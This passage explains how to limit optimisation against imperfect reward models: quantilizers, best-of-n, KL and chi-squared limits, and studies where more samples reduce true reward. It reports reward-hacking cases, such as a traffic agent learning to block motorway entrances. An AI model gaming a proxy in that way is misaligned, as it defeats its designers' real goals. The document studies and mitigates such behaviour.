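The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/γ(a)) over actions drawn from the policy π. It is zero when π equals γ and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives this formula and one for the mean squared density ratio, n²/(2n − 1). For the quantilizer, the KL divergence is ln(1/q) and the mean squared density ratio is 1/q.

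The quantilizer has the higher mean percentile because, by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, no policy under the same cap can do better. Best-of-10 stays closer to the base distribution and returns an answer from outside the top tenth 35 per cent of the time.

These formulas assume that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL formula can greatly overstate the true value when n is large compared with the number of distinct answers. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

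### Which limit suits which error

All three measures of distance in the table belong to the Rényi family. A density cap limits the one of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio. The logarithm of the mean squared ratio has order 2. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), the KL divergence has order 1, and the divergence never falls as the order rises. A density cap therefore limits all three measures, but a limit on the KL divergence does not limit the largest ratio.

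The next table compares four policies that all reach a mean percentile of 0.95. The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared density ratio minus 1.

| Policy | Largest density ratio | Mean squared density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 10 | 2.303 |
| Best policy under a chi-squared limit | 13.3 | 8.89 | 2.090 |
| Best policy under a KL limit | 20 | 10.0 | 1.996 |
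| Best-of-19 | 19 | 9.76 | 1.997 |

Each of the first three policies has the lowest value of the measure it limits, and best-of-19 nearly matches the best policy under a KL limit. The designers' choice depends on what they know about the errors in the score, much as a hedger's choice of loss function depends on how much a shortfall of each size matters.

If the designers know only that the average hidden cost under γ is at most k, an adversary can put all of it on one rare action, and the density cap is the right limit. Suppose they also know that the mean squared error is small. A hidden cost c on an action with base probability p adds p·c to the mean error but p·c² to the mean squared error. For a one-in-a-million action, a mean error of 1 allows a cost of a million, whereas a mean squared error of 1 allows a cost of only 1,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under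 π is at most

√(mean squared density ratio) × √(mean squared error under γ),

so the designers should limit the chi-squared divergence.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a selection method on this bound. The method drops answers that score below a threshold and multiplies the base probability of each remaining answer by (score − threshold)/β, where β is a constant. The program draws from this distribution by rejection sampling, so drawing more candidates does not by itself make the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that the method has the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. With best-of-n, increasing n finds better answers but also exposes the program to more scoring errors. If the root-mean-square error is ε, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, even at the best n. For an ε of 0.001, that is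 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

The gap can be much smaller in easier cases. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.032, the chi-squared policy can guarantee a value of about 0.856, best-of-19 about 0.851 and a 0.1-quantilizer about 0.850.

Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the new method by 12.4 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because they tuned its parameter β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

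A chi-squared limit also suits a proxy that correlates with the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the correlation is r under the base policy. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and each gain is in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. For a single choice with evenly spread scores, it follows that a q-quantilizer is sure to beat the base distribution if 3q(1 − q) is greater than 1 − r². Keeping the top half requires a correlation above 0.5. Keeping the top tenth requires one above 0.85, and keeping the top hundredth one above 0.985.

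Laidlaw and colleagues tested several limits in five environments. In a traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, an unrestricted agent learned to block motorway entrances so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward in two other tasks, with each limit set to its best strength.

| Policy | Controlling a patient's glucose | Training a language model |
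|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 | 16.4 |
| No limit | −599,000 | 9.2 |
| KL limit | −48,900 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared limit | −47,600 | 16.9 |

In the glucose task, the choice of what to limit mattered more than the choice of measure. The table shows results for limits on how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. When the chi-squared limit applied only to the action probabilities in each state, the reward was −74,800, no better than the base policy. Small changes in each dose added up to large changes in the patient's glucose, as in the earlier examples where limiting each decision did not limit the whole sequence.

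Developers who train language models on human feedback usually use a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the base distribution a score exceeds t with probability t^−3, for t ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. A policy that scores above a million once in 10,000 tries, and otherwise behaves like the base distribution, raises the average by about 150 with a KL divergence of only 0.003. If the extreme scores are all errors, the designers have gained nothing. Either of the other limits would rule this policy out, because its largest density ratio is 10^14 and its mean squared ratio is 10^10.

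If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper bound, relaxing the KL penalty raises that utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues also study a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, light-tailed independent errors again allow unlimited gains. But if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true utility, the average true utility returns to its level under the base distribution. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

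### When more samples make the answer worse

Let Q(x) be the average true reward of answers at percentile x. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of Q(x) weighted by n·x^(n−1). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that as n grows, this expected reward changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q never falls, taking more samples never lowers the expected reward. If Q rises to a peak and then falls, the expected reward can also rise and then fall.

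The shape of Q depends on the errors in the proxy. For a bounded true reward and independent errors, Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n keeps improving as n grows if the errors are normally distributed, and levels off if they have exponential tails. With heavier tails, the expected true reward eventually falls back to that of a single random answer. Normally distributed errors can also reduce true reward if they vary most for the worst answers. In one simulation of this kind, the proxy ranked 83 per cent of pairs of answers correctly, but the true reward from best-of-n still fell as n grew.

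The same effect appears when answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds have normally distributed scores, accuracy first improves and later collapses when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. The highest scores of the two kinds draw level at roughly

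n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turning point n* is about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that under best-of-n and similar methods, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state as a theorem that these are the only patterns for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. If Q(x) = x − x^10 + x^100, for example, the value of best-of-n rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and climbs towards 1 after that. The claim holds when Q itself changes direction only once.

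Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the stopping point from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves

∫ Q(x)·(1 + n·ln x)·x^(n−1) dx = 0

for n. At the solution, the true reward of the answers that best-of-n would return has no correlation with the logarithm of their percentile, so slightly more selection brings neither gain nor loss. Suppose Q(x) equals x up to the 99th percentile and zero above it. The solution is about 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 both have an expected true reward of 0.81. At n = 100 it is down to 0.36. The best quantilizer in this example has q at 0.14 and an expected true reward of 0.86, because it puts less weight on the worthless top 1 per cent than best-of-10 does.

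Khalaf and colleagues use "hedging" to mean relying less on the highest proxy score, to avoid the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This is not quantile hedging, because there is no claim to cover and no pricing measure.

Khalaf and colleagues also use soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. In one experiment they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true score for the top few per cent. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with the best setting had a true score 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 samples or more. HedgeTune needs true scores to find such settings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores once, from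 a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use.

A sample of true scores provides little information about percentiles it barely covers. Gui and colleagues show that a fault in the top fraction δ of answers has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a curve that is still rising at n = 100 could still fall by n = 10,000. On public data with 32 answers per prompt, they found few cases in which more samples hurt, all of them in code generation. Capping n at that scale would therefore often make little difference. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model scored answers without being given the questions. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

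### Marking down unusual answers

Designers can also try to correct the score instead of limiting selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, and the method subtracts a multiple of the network's error from the score. The program then takes the best of n as usual.

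Yu and colleagues generated answers with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
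| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline and raises the peak. On the other two benchmarks, which cover harder mathematics and varied reasoning problems, the reward model's score is misleading, and picking the most typical answer without using the score works best.

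Like a quantilizer, the penalty relies on typical behaviour, but it has no comparable guarantee. At n = 512, an answer can still become up to 512 times as likely as under the base distribution. The method is safe only if it penalises whatever the reward model overrates, and an answer can be wrong without looking unusual. When the penalty works, however, the method can take full advantage of a large n, which a strict cap cannot. Yu and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' method on these grounds, because it holds back every departure from the base distribution, whether or not the score is likely to be wrong there.

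### A robot that chooses among 75 plans

Selection mistakes can cause physical harm when the candidates are movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. A trained policy generated up to 75 short plans from the current camera image and instruction. A second simulation, the verifier, predicted the result of each plan and scored it for progress and safety. The robot carried out the highest-scoring plan for five steps and then chose again.

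They added three kinds of error to the verifier: random noise of 10 centimetres in each coordinate of the predicted object positions, simulated arms that responded too weakly, and simulated arms that responded too strongly. They ran each of 60 test cases ten times per condition.

| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
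| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, then, selection with a faulty verifier still helped. It kept about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations. Performance on some tasks got much worse. When the robot handed over a soda can and the predicted positions were noisy, completion fell from 50 per cent at n = 5 to 10 per cent at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases because the effect was clear in them, so these cases do not represent the average.

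Rejecting every plan with a predicted violation did not solve the problem. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe plan in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include an unsafe plan for which the verifier predicted no violation.

Soft selection among the 75 plans helped somewhat. When the arm was simulated as too weak, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. With noisy positions, safe completion rose by only about one point, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. The 53.0 per cent is higher than the 49.8 per cent achieved by always taking the top plan with a perfect verifier. With 600 episodes in each condition, that difference may be chance, but it could also be real, because even the perfect verifier looks only five steps ahead and its score is therefore a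 proxy for finishing the task.

Khattar and colleagues cap the density of each choice at 75 but set no separate limit for a whole episode. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the robot may choose up to 40 times. The density of the whole sequence is therefore capped only at 75^40, or about 10^75.

### Some pressure can beat none

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a general argument for stopping optimisation partway. In their model, a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment does no great harm, but an agent that knows the environment perfectly and maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries a vast amount of information about the true reward. The catastrophe result assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent.

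They then add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to an even mixture of the best ignorant policies. They prove that, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and still allows some positive level of optimisation pressure to beat every ignorant policy. The proof requires only that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value.

A calculation for small pressure λ shows why this is plausible. The penalised agent multiplies each policy's probability by the exponential of λ times the policy's proxy value. For small λ, this changes the true value by about λ times the covariance of proxy and true value across the mixture. If that covariance is positive on average, a little pressure raises the true value. As λ grows, the agent puts more probability on the policies with the highest proxy values, where a higher proxy value may no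 longer go with a higher true value.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and designers may have a different one. It also gives no value for λ. It covers optimisation limited by a KL penalty, so it does not show that a quantilizer would be the best way to limit optimisation.

### Leaving out the highest scores

Skipping the highest-scoring actions because their scores may be the least reliable can fail badly when designers know only an error budget. As an earlier example showed, the error may lie just below the cutoff.

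Avoiding the top percentiles of the proxy score is optimal when the agent knows Q and Q declines there. Under a density cap, the best policy by the Neyman–Pearson lemma then draws from the percentiles where Q is highest, instead of those where the proxy score is highest. Without a cap, the agent should always take the action at the peak of Q. It has no reason to randomise, because it no longer faces an unknown error.

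Suppose half of all answers are right and half are wrong, and an answer's score is 1 or 0 accordingly, plus a random error. Let the error follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average size of the error is infinite. An answer with score s is then right with probability

(1 + s²) / (2 + s² + (s − 1)²).

The share of right answers peaks at 72 per cent at a score of 1.62, which is exactly the 75th percentile. It falls to 64 per cent at the 90th percentile and 52 per cent at the 99th. The best quantilizer keeps the top three eighths of answers and is right 67 per cent of the time, while a 0.01-quantilizer is right only 51 per cent of the time. Sampling from about a tenth of the distribution around the 75th percentile still gives 72 per cent, so a designer can keep a density cap of about 10 here with almost no loss of accuracy.

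If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the 75th percentile would be a poor choice, because answers there are right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent at the 99th percentile. The best percentile therefore depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where designers have the least data.

Skipping a small share of the top-ranked answers can still be worthwhile as insurance. In the earlier example, an answer at percentile x is worth x, except for 1 per cent of answers, which are worthless. Suppose the designers are unsure where the worthless answers are. They can sample from the top tenth, or skip the top 1 per cent and sample from the next tenth.

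| Location of the worthless answers | Sampling from the top tenth | Skipping the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Next 1 per cent | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The top tenth has the better worst case, as Taylor's theorem implies, but only by about 0.01. If these are the only two possibilities, skipping the top 1 per cent has the higher expected value whenever the designers think the worthless answers have more than about a one in ten chance of being at the very top.
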